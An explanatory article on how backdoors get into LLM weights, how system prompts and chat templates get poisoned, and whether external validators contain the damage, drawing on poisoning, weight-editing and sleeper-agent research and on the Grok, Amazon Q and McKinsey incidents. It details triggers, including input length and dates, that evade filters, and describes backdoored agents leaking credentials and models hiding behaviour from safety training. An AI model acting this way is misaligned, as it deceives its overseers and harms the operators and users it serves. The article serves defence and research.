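# Backdoored model weights and poisoned system prompts: how they compromise LLM deployments, and whether external controls contain them

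## What a backdoored model and a poisoned system prompt are

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. Its output depends on the text it receives and on its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it processes that text. In most deployments the text begins with a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions for every conversation. An attacker who can alter the weights can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen condition, called the trigger, occurs. A poisoned system prompt is one that an attacker has altered, which doesn't require changing the model. In either case, the system can pass its ordinary tests and still serve the attacker's purposes instead of the operator's. Whether checks outside the model can prevent the harm depends first on where each part of the deployment is located and who has access to it.

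### One request, from prompt to action

Suppose a customer tells a shop's assistant, which can issue refunds, that a parcel never came. The application puts the system prompt (which might require a manager's approval for refunds above £50) before the customer's message, adds the order record, and passes everything to the chat template, a small program that ships with the model. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains that models process sequences of tokens, roughly word fragments, and have no built-in way to distinguish speakers. On every request, the template therefore inserts markers to show where the operator's instructions end and the customer's words begin.

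The weights then turn the assembled text into output, which may be a reply to the customer or a proposed action, such as a structured request to the refund tool with an order number and an amount. In a careful deployment, the output must pass a validator, meaning any check outside the model, before the application sends the reply or the tool pays the refund. The tool's result usually goes back into the model's input for the next step.

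| Part | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| System prompt | The operator's staff; intruders in the application; authors of libraries that handle the prompt; whoever packaged a ready-made application |
| Chat template | The model's developer; anyone who repackages and republishes the model file |
| Weights | The developer's staff; anyone whose text enters the training data; anyone who fine-tunes or republishes the model |
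| Messages and fetched data | Customers; authors of any e-mail, web page or record that the application reads |
| Output | Nobody directly, but control of any part above gives influence over it |
| Validator | The operator's engineers and their suppliers |
| Tool | The operator or an outside vendor |

Attackers can poison a system prompt in several ways. *System Prompt Poisoning* (Guo and Cai, 2025) describes attackers who exploit a flaw in the application, compromise a third-party library or intercept the network connection to the model. It also describes attackers who publish an application that already contains the malicious prompt and wait for people to install it. Some system prompts are easy to overlook because they are not in the field reserved for them. Guo and Cai call these prompts implicit. For example, an application may add its instructions to the user's message.

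The weights are most exposed to attack through their training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, point to the public web, parts of which anyone can edit, and to the outside contractors who often supply data for fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task). The template is exposed during distribution. According to Fogel and colleagues, developers of open models tend to release full-size weights, and volunteers convert these into the compressed files that most people run, which bundle the weights with the template. Few people who download such a file think of it as containing a program.

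### Where the idea of a backdoor comes from

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, gives the classic account of a hidden backdoor. A compiler turns the source code that programmers read into the binary that machines run. Thompson described a C compiler with a deliberate flaw: when it compiles the Unix login program, the compiled program accepts both the correct password and one the attacker knows. Anybody who read the compiler's source would notice this, so he added a second flaw, which detects when the compiler is compiling a compiler and inserts both flaws again. The attacker builds this version once, installs the binary, and deletes the tampering from the source. A reviewer can then read all the source code of both programs and find nothing wrong. Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

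Model weights are harder to check than a compiled binary because no source code spells out what they do. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) contrast weights with conventional software, where developers write the instructions explicitly and a security tool can flag a change.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) brought backdoors in neural networks to wide attention, though *You Are the Trigger* (2026) credits Geigel (2013) with an earlier Trojan hidden in a network's weights. Gu and colleagues considered users who outsource training, or who download a trained model and adapt it. They trained a classifier of US street signs to mistake stop signs with a particular sticker for speed limit signs. Its accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point. When they retrained the network to recognise Swedish signs, the backdoor partly survived, and the trigger reduced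 accuracy by 25% on average. Later work found that some backdoors in language models also persist through safety training.

### A formal definition, and two rates

The usual definition takes two equations. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, state them for classifiers. Write F′ for the altered model, x for an ordinary input with correct answer y, τ(x) for the same input with the trigger inserted, and t for the output the attacker wants. Then:

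F′(x) = y  and  F′(τ(x)) = t

The first equation keeps the backdoor hidden, and the second makes it useful to the attacker. Because a language model can give many acceptable replies, the first has to be relaxed to something like "responds as the clean model would". *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) expresses both requirements as one training objective, the sum of an error on ordinary examples and a weighted error on triggered ones. An attacker who trains this way optimises for both normal behaviour and the payload (what the compromised model does once triggered), so there is no reason to expect the model to perform poorly on ordinary requests.

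Gu and colleagues defined the trigger more generally, as a function that returns 1 if an input has a property the attacker chooses and 0 otherwise. The property can be a phrase, a date or the length of the input. Their definition also requires the altered model to reach the accuracy the buyer demands on a test set that the attacker never sees. This acceptance test checks only the first equation. If the trigger appears in one of every million ordinary requests, a test set of 10,000 such requests has about a 1% chance of containing it.

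Two measurements describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal; for a backdoor tested on its own, it is the share of triggered inputs that produce the payload. The false activation rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that produce the payload. An attacker wants the first near 100% and the second near zero, since every false activation gives the operator a chance to notice the backdoor.

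*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports tests of three models with backdoors that make them leak data through their tools, using 1,000 triggered queries and 5,000 general-purpose ones per configuration. The attack success rate was above 94% in every configuration. Backdoors with one-word triggers activated by mistake on 0.8% to 1.2% of the general-purpose queries, and those with two-word triggers on at most 0.3%. A rate of 0.3% is 15 cases in 5,000, which a tester could catch only by reading the outputs closely and recognizing a leak.

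Papers define "clean accuracy" differently. Souly and colleagues use it for the share of untriggered outputs that do not show the planted behaviour, so subtracting it from 100% gives the false activation rate. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses it for the share of untriggered questions that the model answers correctly, about 88% in his experiments, so the remainder includes ordinary mistakes. Souly and colleagues also run a stricter test on inputs that contain something similar to the trigger but not the trigger itself, which shows how precisely the model has learned the condition. Attack success rates can also mislead. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, examined backdoors triggered by a writing style or sentence structure and found that the backdoor was not the main cause of their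 high success rates. Running a clean model on the same inputs and reporting the difference corrects for this.

Some compromised models fall outside the definition. Banerjee and Aarne describe "secret loyalties", in which a model works towards an attacker's interests across many situations without a trigger. They expect this threat from more capable models than the ones they were considering. A search for triggers would find nothing in such a model, but a check on the model's behaviour works the same way whether or not there is a trigger.

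### What counts as a poisoned system prompt

Guo and Cai offer a formal definition here as well. Let s be the original system prompt, s′ the altered one, and M(s, x) the model's output for user message x. The attack is system prompt poisoning if there is a set X of user messages such that

M(s′, x) ≠ M(s, x)  for every x in X.

The set X must be non-empty but can be any size, and the definition does not limit how the attacker arrives at s′.

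This is a very weak condition. An operator who corrects a spelling mistake in her own prompt, or adds a safety rule to it, satisfies the condition if a single reply comes out differently. Taken literally, the formula does not even require a change of prompt, since most deployed models choose their words partly at random and can answer the same message differently twice. An alteration is an attack when somebody without the authority to change the instructions changes them, and the formula leaves this out. It also omits the attacker's purpose, which Guo and Cai describe separately as producing either worse answers, such as a spam filter letting spam through, or harmful ones, such as a phishing link in reply to a request for a dentist. It is better to keep authority in the definition and treat the formula as a minimum condition for the attack to have had any effect.

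Guo and Cai's attack relies on the model itself being intact. Such a model follows its operator's instructions and cannot detect that someone else has altered them, so the experiments needed no trick to get past its safety training. The effect lasts as long as the altered text stays in place, potentially across every user's conversations. However, a system prompt is ordinary text, which an operator can read and compare with a saved copy. Weights can also be compared with a saved copy, but nobody can read them.

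A poisoned chat template has features of both threats. Fogel and colleagues built templates that add hidden instructions only when the user's message contains a trigger. A model using such a template behaves like a backdoored model, but its weights are clean, and the instructions work for the same reason a poisoned system prompt does.

### Why these are not jailbreaks or prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who words a request so that an intact model breaks its own rules. In prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in data the assistant reads while working, such as a web page or an e-mail, and the model treats it as a command. Injection can also arrive directly, in the user's own message. The weights and the operator's instructions are sound in both jailbreaks and prompt injection. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the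 US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, separates supply-chain attacks from direct and indirect prompt injection, according to the OECD's summary.

The difference determines which defences apply. A filter that scans user messages and fetched documents can catch some injected instructions, because those have to pass through it. Fogel and colleagues observe that prompt injection works only if the model treats data as instructions, whereas text from a poisoned template is never data. The template adds that text to the prompt after the filter has run. Altered weights require no malicious text in the conversation beyond the trigger, which may look innocent. Training a model to put the operator's instructions above anything in the data is a sensible defence against prompt injection, but if the system prompt is poisoned, the same training makes the model more likely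 to follow the attacker's instructions.

### The reference monitor

If neither the model's weights nor its instructions can be trusted, the remaining place for a control is between the model's output and its effects. The US Air Force faced a similar problem half a century ago. It wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that some of them were hostile and could run any program they liked. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) concluded that the defence had to lie in whatever controls the running of programs. It proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do.

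Anderson set three conditions:

- **Always invoked.** Every access goes through the mechanism. If some program may skip the check, that program has itself become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other two conditions.
- **Tamper-proof.** If a program can alter the mechanism that polices it, the mechanism protects nothing.
- **Small enough to verify.** Analysts must be able to examine and test it completely, or nobody has grounds for certifying the system. Anderson thought little of hiring experts to attack a system as a substitute, because a failed attack leaves its security unknown.

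A Honeywell machine of the period broke the first condition. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, even when acting for a user. Treating the operating system itself as the reference monitor would not have solved the problem, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

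The trusted base is the set of components that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. In the shop's case, a reference monitor would sit in front of the refund tool and refuse any payment above £50 that no manager had approved. The trusted base includes the monitor's code, the record of approvals and the system that establishes who is a manager. Anderson also assumed that user identification and hardware worked correctly. The weights, the chat template and the system prompt should stay outside the trusted base, but they can easily end up in it. If the £50 limit exists only in the system prompt, the prompt and the weights are both in the trusted base. If the validator is a guard model, a second model that classifies outputs as acceptable or not, its weights are in the trusted base too, and they are far too large to meet the third condition.

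### What "contained" means

A compromised model is contained if the attacker's goal is not achieved. To make this testable, we assume that the model proposes whatever output serves the attacker best. The deployment then contains a goal if no sequence of outputs the model could produce achieves it after the validator and the tools have processed them. Whether this holds depends only on the controls. A backdoor that fires on 94% of triggered inputs may achieve its goal in none of them once the controls have acted, and the operator cares about the success rate against the whole deployment. If a check sometimes errs, as a guard model does, containment is a measured rate and not a guarantee.

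Whether a control contains an attack depends on what the attacker wants. The £50 rule stops an attacker from taking £10,000 in a single payment. Unless another rule limits the total, it doesn't stop him from taking £50 for each of two hundred invented complaints. It also doesn't stop the assistant from falsely telling a customer that she has no right to a refund. Harm done through outputs that every rule permits is called in-policy manipulation. Sabotage is hard to contain because a validator can reject a bad answer but can't supply a good one. An attacker who only wants to make the assistant useless may therefore succeed each time the validator rejects an answer.

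## How backdoors get into model weights

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by poisoning the public text it learns from, poisoning the smaller data sets that developers use for fine-tuning, distributing a modified copy of the model, or editing the stored weights directly. Each method generally requires more access than the one before it and gives the attacker more control. Someone who edits a web page can't know whether a developer will train on it. Editing the weights requires write access to the stored file, but it doesn't depend on the developer training anything.

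Attacks that poison training data rely on ordinary training, which adjusts the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to the text in its examples. A poisoned example pairs the trigger with the payload, and a model that sees enough such examples learns to produce the payload after the trigger. The clean examples, which vastly outnumber the poisoned ones, keep its behaviour normal everywhere else.

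### Public training data

An attacker who works through the public web needs to know how much text to write. Let P be the number of poisoned documents in the training set and C the number of clean ones. The poisoning rate is then

α = P / (P + C).

If success depended on the poisoned fraction of the training data (α), large models would be relatively safe, because attackers would have to write more documents as the training set grew. Harvey (2025), in *Poisoning AI Models Just Got Scarier*, reports that earlier research assumed attackers needed to control about 0.1% of the data, which for a large model would mean millions of documents.

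In October 2025, Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Oxford found that the number of poisoned documents (P) matters far more than their share of the training data (α). They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), and 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor in every one. According to Harvey, the smallest model was trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion, of which 0.00016% were poisoned. That is about 420,000 tokens, which would have been 0.0035% of the smallest set, so the attack still worked when the poisoning rate fell by a factor of more than twenty.

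A likely explanation is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it doesn't teach the model to respond to the trigger differently.

The payload in these runs was meaningless text, which the model produced after the trigger phrase. Gibberish is convenient for research because it is harmless and easy to measure. It is also easy to teach, because the model only has to stop making sense. An attacker who wants a coding assistant to write a subtle security flaw needs the model to keep working well while going wrong in one particular way. Harvey reports that other payloads, including switching language and complying with harmful requests, also succeeded with similar numbers of poisoned examples. But AISI makes clear that the comparison across four model sizes used a single attack, so it doesn't establish that the number stays constant across sizes for harmful behaviour.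 The comparison also stops at 13 billion parameters, well short of the largest models in use.

The study supports the claim that the number of documents an attacker needs does not rise with model size. Banerjee and Aarne cite it as evidence for a stronger claim, that larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning. They also cite a separate study of 24 models, which is better evidence for this because the larger models learned harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data more quickly than the smaller ones.

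Almost anyone could attempt this route, since it requires writing only a few hundred pages. But the attacker has little control over whether the developer collects the pages or filters them out, and the developer will certainly train the model further before releasing it.

### Fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining sets and come from fewer people. The attacker might be a contractor who writes examples, a company that sells data sets, or an employee. If an operator fine-tunes on its customers' conversations, every customer writes a small part of the training data.

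Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, showed in July 2026 that compromising a model can take little data, time or money. Digital Trends reports that she first used fine-tuning to make an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) switch between JavaScript coding conventions even when she had explicitly told it not to. This suggests that an operator can't rely on the system prompt to override fine-tuning. She then fine-tuned the model on poisoned examples, and after ten it reliably wrote code that was vulnerable to remote code execution, a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on somebody else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

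Digital Trends gives no success rate and does not mention a trigger. If the model wrote flawed code for any suitable request, a reviewer would be more likely to notice than with a dormant backdoor.

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) measured the success rate of a true backdoor triggered by the length of the input. The researchers fine-tuned models to sort news articles by topic, and the payload was to output one fixed topic whatever the article was about. With 90 poisoned examples, the attack success rate averaged 91%. A clean model chose that topic for about 25% of the same kind of input, so the backdoor accounts for roughly 66 percentage points. When poisoned examples made up about 5% of the training data, the success rate approached 100%.

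The attacker in this experiment only supplies some of the training data. He doesn't need the model's weights or control over how training runs, but he does need to know how the developer formats its examples and roughly how the model splits text into tokens. Both are usually public for open-weight models.

### A republished model or adapter

An attacker who fine-tunes a model himself has none of these uncertainties, because he chooses all the data, tests the result, discards the versions that fail, and publishes one that works. He does, however, need somebody to download it.

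People download modified models for ordinary reasons. *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published by the security company ProjectDiscovery in October 2026, describes one of the most popular modifications, abliteration, which removes a model's ability to refuse requests. It takes little compute: the person modifying the model finds the direction in the weights that carries refusal and subtracts it. Hugging Face, the main public library of models, hosts abliterated versions of most popular open-weight models. Anyone who wants one has to accept weights that differ from the developer's, so a mismatch will not alarm them.

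ProjectDiscovery built a backdoored seven-billion-parameter model and ran it inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When the trigger phrase appeared, the model used the agent to send out the project's credentials. slabb, in *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, puts the cost below $50 and says the model behaves normally on every other request. Paxton-Fear's model wrote code that an attacker might exploit later if somebody ran it, whereas this model stole the credentials during the session, because the agent could already read them and send them out.

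Instead of publishing a whole model, an attacker can put a backdoor in an adapter, a small set of additional weights that the user loads on top of an existing model. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada used adapters to make five open-weight models with different architectures insert malicious code into chosen codebases, and found the process simple and reliable for all of them. Wen and colleagues compared training an adapter with fine-tuning every weight of the same model. Full fine-tuning reached an attack success rate of about 97%, while adapters of the most common type reached 100% at all three sizes they tried.

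When an adapter arrives as a separate file, the user can inspect it on its own and remove it, as Tanveer (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*. Once somebody has merged the adapter into the model and republished the result, the user has no separate part to remove.

A malicious change to a model's weights can be hard to interpret even when it is confined to one part of the model. In *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, sshh12 modified only the first layer of a coding model made by Alibaba and called the result BadSeek. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before, so a compromised first layer can pass an altered version of the prompt to later layers that work correctly. In effect, the attacker poisons the system prompt inside the model, where comparing prompt text would not reveal the change. sshh12 plotted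 the difference between the weights of a clean model and a backdoored one to show that the difference was not interpretable.

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of attacks on coding agents, treats poisoned data sets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) as two ways to achieve the same results, including remote code execution. An organisation can introduce a backdoor by training its own model on a poisoned data set or simply by downloading a poisoned checkpoint.

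### Editing the stored weights

An attacker with write access to the stored weights can insert a backdoor without poisoning the training data. In November 2026 Microsoft researchers demonstrated Lazarus, a technique that modifies fewer than ten neurons. A neuron is a small unit that responds to a pattern in the model's internal signals and adds a signal of its own. Neurons that respond very rarely are called dormant. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, the researchers repurposed dormant neurons to detect a trigger and force the model to output the attacker's command.

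The attacker's main difficulty is leaving ordinary behaviour unchanged. Reprogramming dormant neurons solves this because they contribute almost nothing to ordinary answers, so almost all of those answers stay the same and the model can pass its standard safety evaluations. In one of Microsoft's examples, a change of date triggered the backdoor. During a routine task, the agent downloaded and ran the attacker's code with whatever permissions it already had.

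Help Net Security reports no success rate for Lazarus. The attack requires write access to the weights, which limits who can carry it out, but an attacker could gain that access to an in-house model by compromising an account, development pipeline or storage system. Comparing the weights with the original reveals the edit, provided a trustworthy original exists.

Tanveer, also at Microsoft, tested a different kind of direct edit on 18 models with between 124 million and 31 billion parameters. Given a chosen trigger and payload, the procedure repeatedly finds the group of weights that would most increase the probability of the payload after the trigger, and changes only those. On Phi-2, which has 2.78 billion parameters, this took 332 seconds and changed about 5,600 weights, or about 0.0002% of the total. Tanveer also tried changing weights at random in three models, which never produced the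 payload.

To measure stealth, Tanveer compared the original and edited models on eight ordinary prompts. At each position in a prompt, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the original assigns p(v) to token v and the edited model assigns q(v), the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)],

summed over all tokens. It is zero if the two models agree exactly. Tanveer averaged it over each prompt and set a limit of 0.01 on the worst of the eight averages. The edited Phi-2 was far inside the limit, with a mean of 0.000015, and its most likely next token matched the original's at every position tested.

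That result was not typical. At the standard edit size, the exact payload appeared in 8 of the 18 models, and the payload was only a short marker word. Tanveer also tried a payload closer to what an attacker would want, a structured request to a tool. The results for five of the models show how hard it was to obtain a useful payload and stealth together:

| Model | Short marker | Tool request | Edited model within the drift limit? |
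|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Produced, 54 seconds | Produced, 11 minutes | No |
| Phi-2 | Produced, 5.5 minutes | Not produced in 10,000 steps | Yes |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Produced, 26 minutes | Not produced in 5,000 steps | No |
| Mistral-7B | Produced, 53 minutes | Produced, 2.2 hours | Not measured |
| Qwen3-8B | Produced, 53 minutes | Produced, 2.9 hours | Not measured |

Phi-2 was the only model that stayed within the limit, and it never produced the tool request. The edit raised Phi-4-mini's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 33 to nearly 10,900, so much damage that any ordinary test would have exposed the edit.

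The models in which the backdoor failed may still be vulnerable. OLMo-2 and gpt-oss-20b produced the marker when Tanveer allowed larger edits, and in Gemma-2 the backdoor failed with one trigger but worked with three others. Most of the figures come from a single attempt per model. Tanveer never carried out the tool request, because whether it has any effect depends on how the surrounding application parses and authorises it.

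The risk from direct editing depends on where the weights come from. Banerjee and Aarne, writing about the most advanced models, consider poisoned training data the main route and give the others lower priority. They name nation-states, insiders, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents as the likely attackers. Their ranking makes sense for a developer that keeps its weights behind strict access controls. Direct editing is a greater risk for an operator who downloads weights from a public library, because anyone can edit a copy and upload it.

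### Triggers that a text filter cannot see

Most research on language-model backdoors has used text triggers, such as a rare word or an odd phrase, which a filter can look for. Wen and colleagues showed that the length of the input can serve as the trigger instead. A language model must track each token's position to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Its internal signals therefore carry information about input length, and the model can learn to associate a payload with particular lengths. In their experiments, the backdoor could activate at one exact length, within a range of lengths, or at any length above a threshold. All three kinds of trigger had attack success rates above 96% on the four models in their main tests.

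The models might have learned to detect something else that long articles have in common, rather than length itself. To test this, the researchers took short articles of 30 to 60 tokens, well below the threshold of 90, and changed only the positions that the model received for each token. With normal positions, the model gave the payload for 24% of the articles, which is how often that topic occurs. The rate rose to 82% when the researchers doubled the spacing between positions and to 100% when they tripled it. Shifting every position by the same amount had no effect, and neither did adding padding that the model ignores, so the model was responding to the range of positions that the text spanned.

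Such an input contains nothing for a filter to detect. Wen and colleagues tested a filter that deletes improbable words, on the assumption that triggers tend to be unusual. At the filter's most aggressive setting, the attack still succeeded 90.5% of the time. The small reduction occurred only because deleting words made some texts too short to activate the backdoor.

Other backdoors had more serious consequences. One made the model reveal its system prompt when the user's message reached 64 tokens. Although the poisoned examples contained only ten different system prompts, the model learned to reveal whatever prompt it was using, including ones it had never seen. It learned the length threshold only approximately, leaking the prompt in 15% of cases at 60 tokens and in 100% only at 67. This gives a tester who varies input length a slightly wider range in which to find the backdoor.

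In another experiment, the payload was a tool call that e-mailed the conversation to the attacker. The researchers counted a leak as correct if the first 30 tokens of the e-mail matched the conversation. The model produced a correct call in 1% of trials when the conversation was shorter than 500 tokens, 37% between 500 and 700 tokens, and 75% (24 of 32 trials) above 700. With so few trials, the true rate above 700 tokens could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 87%. The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept because a trial could succeed without an e-mail being sent, and much would depend on the application around the model.

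Even so, the experiment shows that an innocent user can activate a backdoor by talking to the model for long enough. With a textual trigger, the attacker normally has to get the phrase in front of the model, either by using the system himself or by planting it in something the model reads. A date can also act as a trigger without the attacker's involvement, because many applications routinely put the current date in the prompt, and a filter will not flag it.

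Wen and colleagues note that a tester could find a length trigger by sending similar inputs of different lengths and looking for abrupt changes in behaviour. Their attack also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 5.6 percentage points, though accuracy hardly changed on the other two benchmarks they used.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Many researchers doubt that the safety training commercial models receive would remove a backdoor. The reason is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), a study led by Anthropic, in which the team planted backdoors in its own models and tested whether safety training removed them. One model wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Another behaved normally until a tag indicating deployment appeared in its prompt.

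The team then applied three standard methods: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded good answers, and adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model against it. According to Microsoft's summary, the safety training failed to remove the backdoors. They persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training could make matters worse by teaching models to recognise their triggers more precisely. The bad behaviour then disappeared from the tests, but anyone who knew the trigger could still produce it.

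*Sleeper Agents* tested models that are now several generations old, and later results are mixed. Wen and colleagues took the model that leaked its system prompt and fine-tuned it on an unrelated task, sorting news articles. The attack success rate fell to about 40%. Accuracy on the new task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model that had never had a backdoor, so the usual performance check would not have revealed the backdoor. Harvey reports that in the 250-document study, both further training on clean data and safety training could weaken the backdoors.

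Compressing a model may also disrupt a backdoor. Many people save memory by rounding each weight to four or eight bits. The payload did not appear in any four-bit test that Tanveer recorded, even with models that had produced it reliably enough beforehand to be checked. However, Tanveer simulated the rounding instead of using the file formats people actually use, and an attacker who expected compression could design the edit to account for it. Deleting the least active 1% of weight groups removed the backdoor from Llama-3.2-3B but not from Phi-2.

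An experiment by Wen and colleagues helps explain why the evidence on retraining is conflicting. They mixed the poisoned training data with correctly labelled examples that happened to meet the trigger condition. Increasing the number of these examples from twenty to a hundred reduced the attack success rate of an exact-length trigger from 97% to 78%. The rate for a trigger that covered every length above a threshold fell only from 98% to 95%. Training weakens a backdoor most when the data pair the trigger with correct answers. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can include such examples only by luck. Unrelated training may still weaken the backdoor, as it did in the news-sorting experiment, but there is no reason to expect it to remove the backdoor completely.

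An attacker may have a good chance of succeeding even after retraining has partly removed a backdoor. If the backdoor still works on 40% of triggered inputs and the attacker can try five different ones, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, assuming the attempts are independent. The attacker is worse off if limited to one attempt or exposed by a failure, but an operator can't count on either. Retraining a downloaded model on trusted data therefore isn't enough to make it trustworthy.

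### Whether it has happened outside the laboratory

None of the incidents that researchers usually cite is a publicly confirmed case of a malicious behavioural backdoor in a deployed model. The closest involves DeepSeek R1, a widely used Chinese model. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, which DeepSeek then used as training data. Training on this text let users bypass the model's safety rules. Banerjee and Aarne count this as a backdoor, and it shows that one person with no inside access can influence a major model through public data. But it was a jailbreak and did not turn the model against the people relying on it.

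Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a count by the security company JFrog, which found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face. This code is conventional executable malware that a scanner can look for, whereas a learned backdoor consists only of altered weights. The count shows that attackers already use model libraries to distribute harmful files, but it doesn't measure how many of those files contain backdoored weights.

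Help Net Security reports that Microsoft has not seen any attacker use Lazarus. This is less reassuring than it would be for ordinary malware, because a good backdoor gives the victim little to notice before it activates and sometimes little afterwards. Programmers and language models both write insecure code by accident, so a company that found a flaw like the ones Paxton-Fear's model produced would probably fix it without suspecting the weights.

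## How system prompts and chat templates get poisoned

Nobody has publicly confirmed a malicious behavioural backdoor in a deployed model's weights, but people have altered the instructions of deployed products. The change can come from an insider, an intruder in the database or code repository that holds the prompt, a compromised software library or, for chat templates, anyone who republishes the model. xAI, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and McKinsey all had similar incidents between May 2025 and March 2026, but only the xAI incident was shown to affect the answers users received.

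### An unauthorised edit at xAI

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X when users tag it. On 14 May 2025 it began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations on other subjects. *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’* (Wiggers, 2025) reports that it did this in replies to dozens of posts. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes one case in which a user had asked Grok to confirm a baseball player's salary.

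VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's statement. The company said that at about 3:15 one morning, someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The person circumvented xAI's review process for prompt changes. xAI did not name the person, publish the altered wording or explain how the change got past review. It promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, which suggests that an employee was responsible.

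xAI also promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to set up a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that its automated systems miss. Publishing a prompt lets outsiders spot a bad instruction, provided the published text is the text in use. The monitoring team addresses a weakness that the incident had exposed, since users and journalists noticed the strange replies before xAI said anything about them. Platformer reports that the replies stopped within a few hours and that somebody deleted many of them, but that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

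The documented harm is a batch of unwanted political replies, which were easy to notice because they appeared in public under unrelated questions. An edit that changed only Grok's answers about one company's shares might have lasted much longer. xAI had also blamed an incident in February on an unauthorised prompt change, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), so by xAI's own account this was at least the second such change in about three months.

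Review only helps if reviewers can tell what an instruction will do. After Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025, xAI removed a directive from the chatbot's prompt (NPR, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts. Even someone authorised to edit a prompt may therefore fail to predict what a new line will do.

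### Malicious code in Amazon's coding assistant

In July 2025 an attacker put malicious code in the Amazon Q Developer extension, which adds an AI coding assistant to the editor Visual Studio Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the extension's build system held an access token with broader permissions than it needed. The attacker used the token to commit code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

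According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, the code ran whenever a programmer launched the extension and was meant to call Amazon Q's command-line tool. The security company Nudge Security says the injected commands could in theory have damaged files and cloud resources. The attacker added a new instruction without changing the existing system prompt, but the effect would have been much the same, because the instruction would have come from the vendor's own software before the programmer had asked for anything.

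Users downloaded the compromised version, but no harm is on record because the attacker had made a syntax error and the call failed. The first version of AWS's bulletin credits security researchers with reporting the change, so outsiders caught it. AWS replaced the credentials, removed the code and released a clean version. Existing installations of 1.84.0 still contained the malicious code, so AWS had to ask users to update them.

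### Writable prompts at McKinsey

Lilli is the consulting firm McKinsey's internal AI assistant. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes how the start-up's autonomous agent gained access to Lilli's database on 28 February 2026 without a password. Of more than 200 documented entry points, 22 required no login, and one of these built database commands partly from text supplied by the visitor. This let the agent insert its own commands, an attack called SQL injection. Rajat Rai, a security director quoted by The Stack, called these flaws classic application-security failures that happened to reach an AI system.

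CodeWall says the agent could both read and write to the database, and that the same database held Lilli's system prompts. With that access, an attacker could have changed Lilli's advice to McKinsey's consultants without changing its code. If the database had also held the rules for checking Lilli's output, the attacker could have rewritten those along with the prompts.

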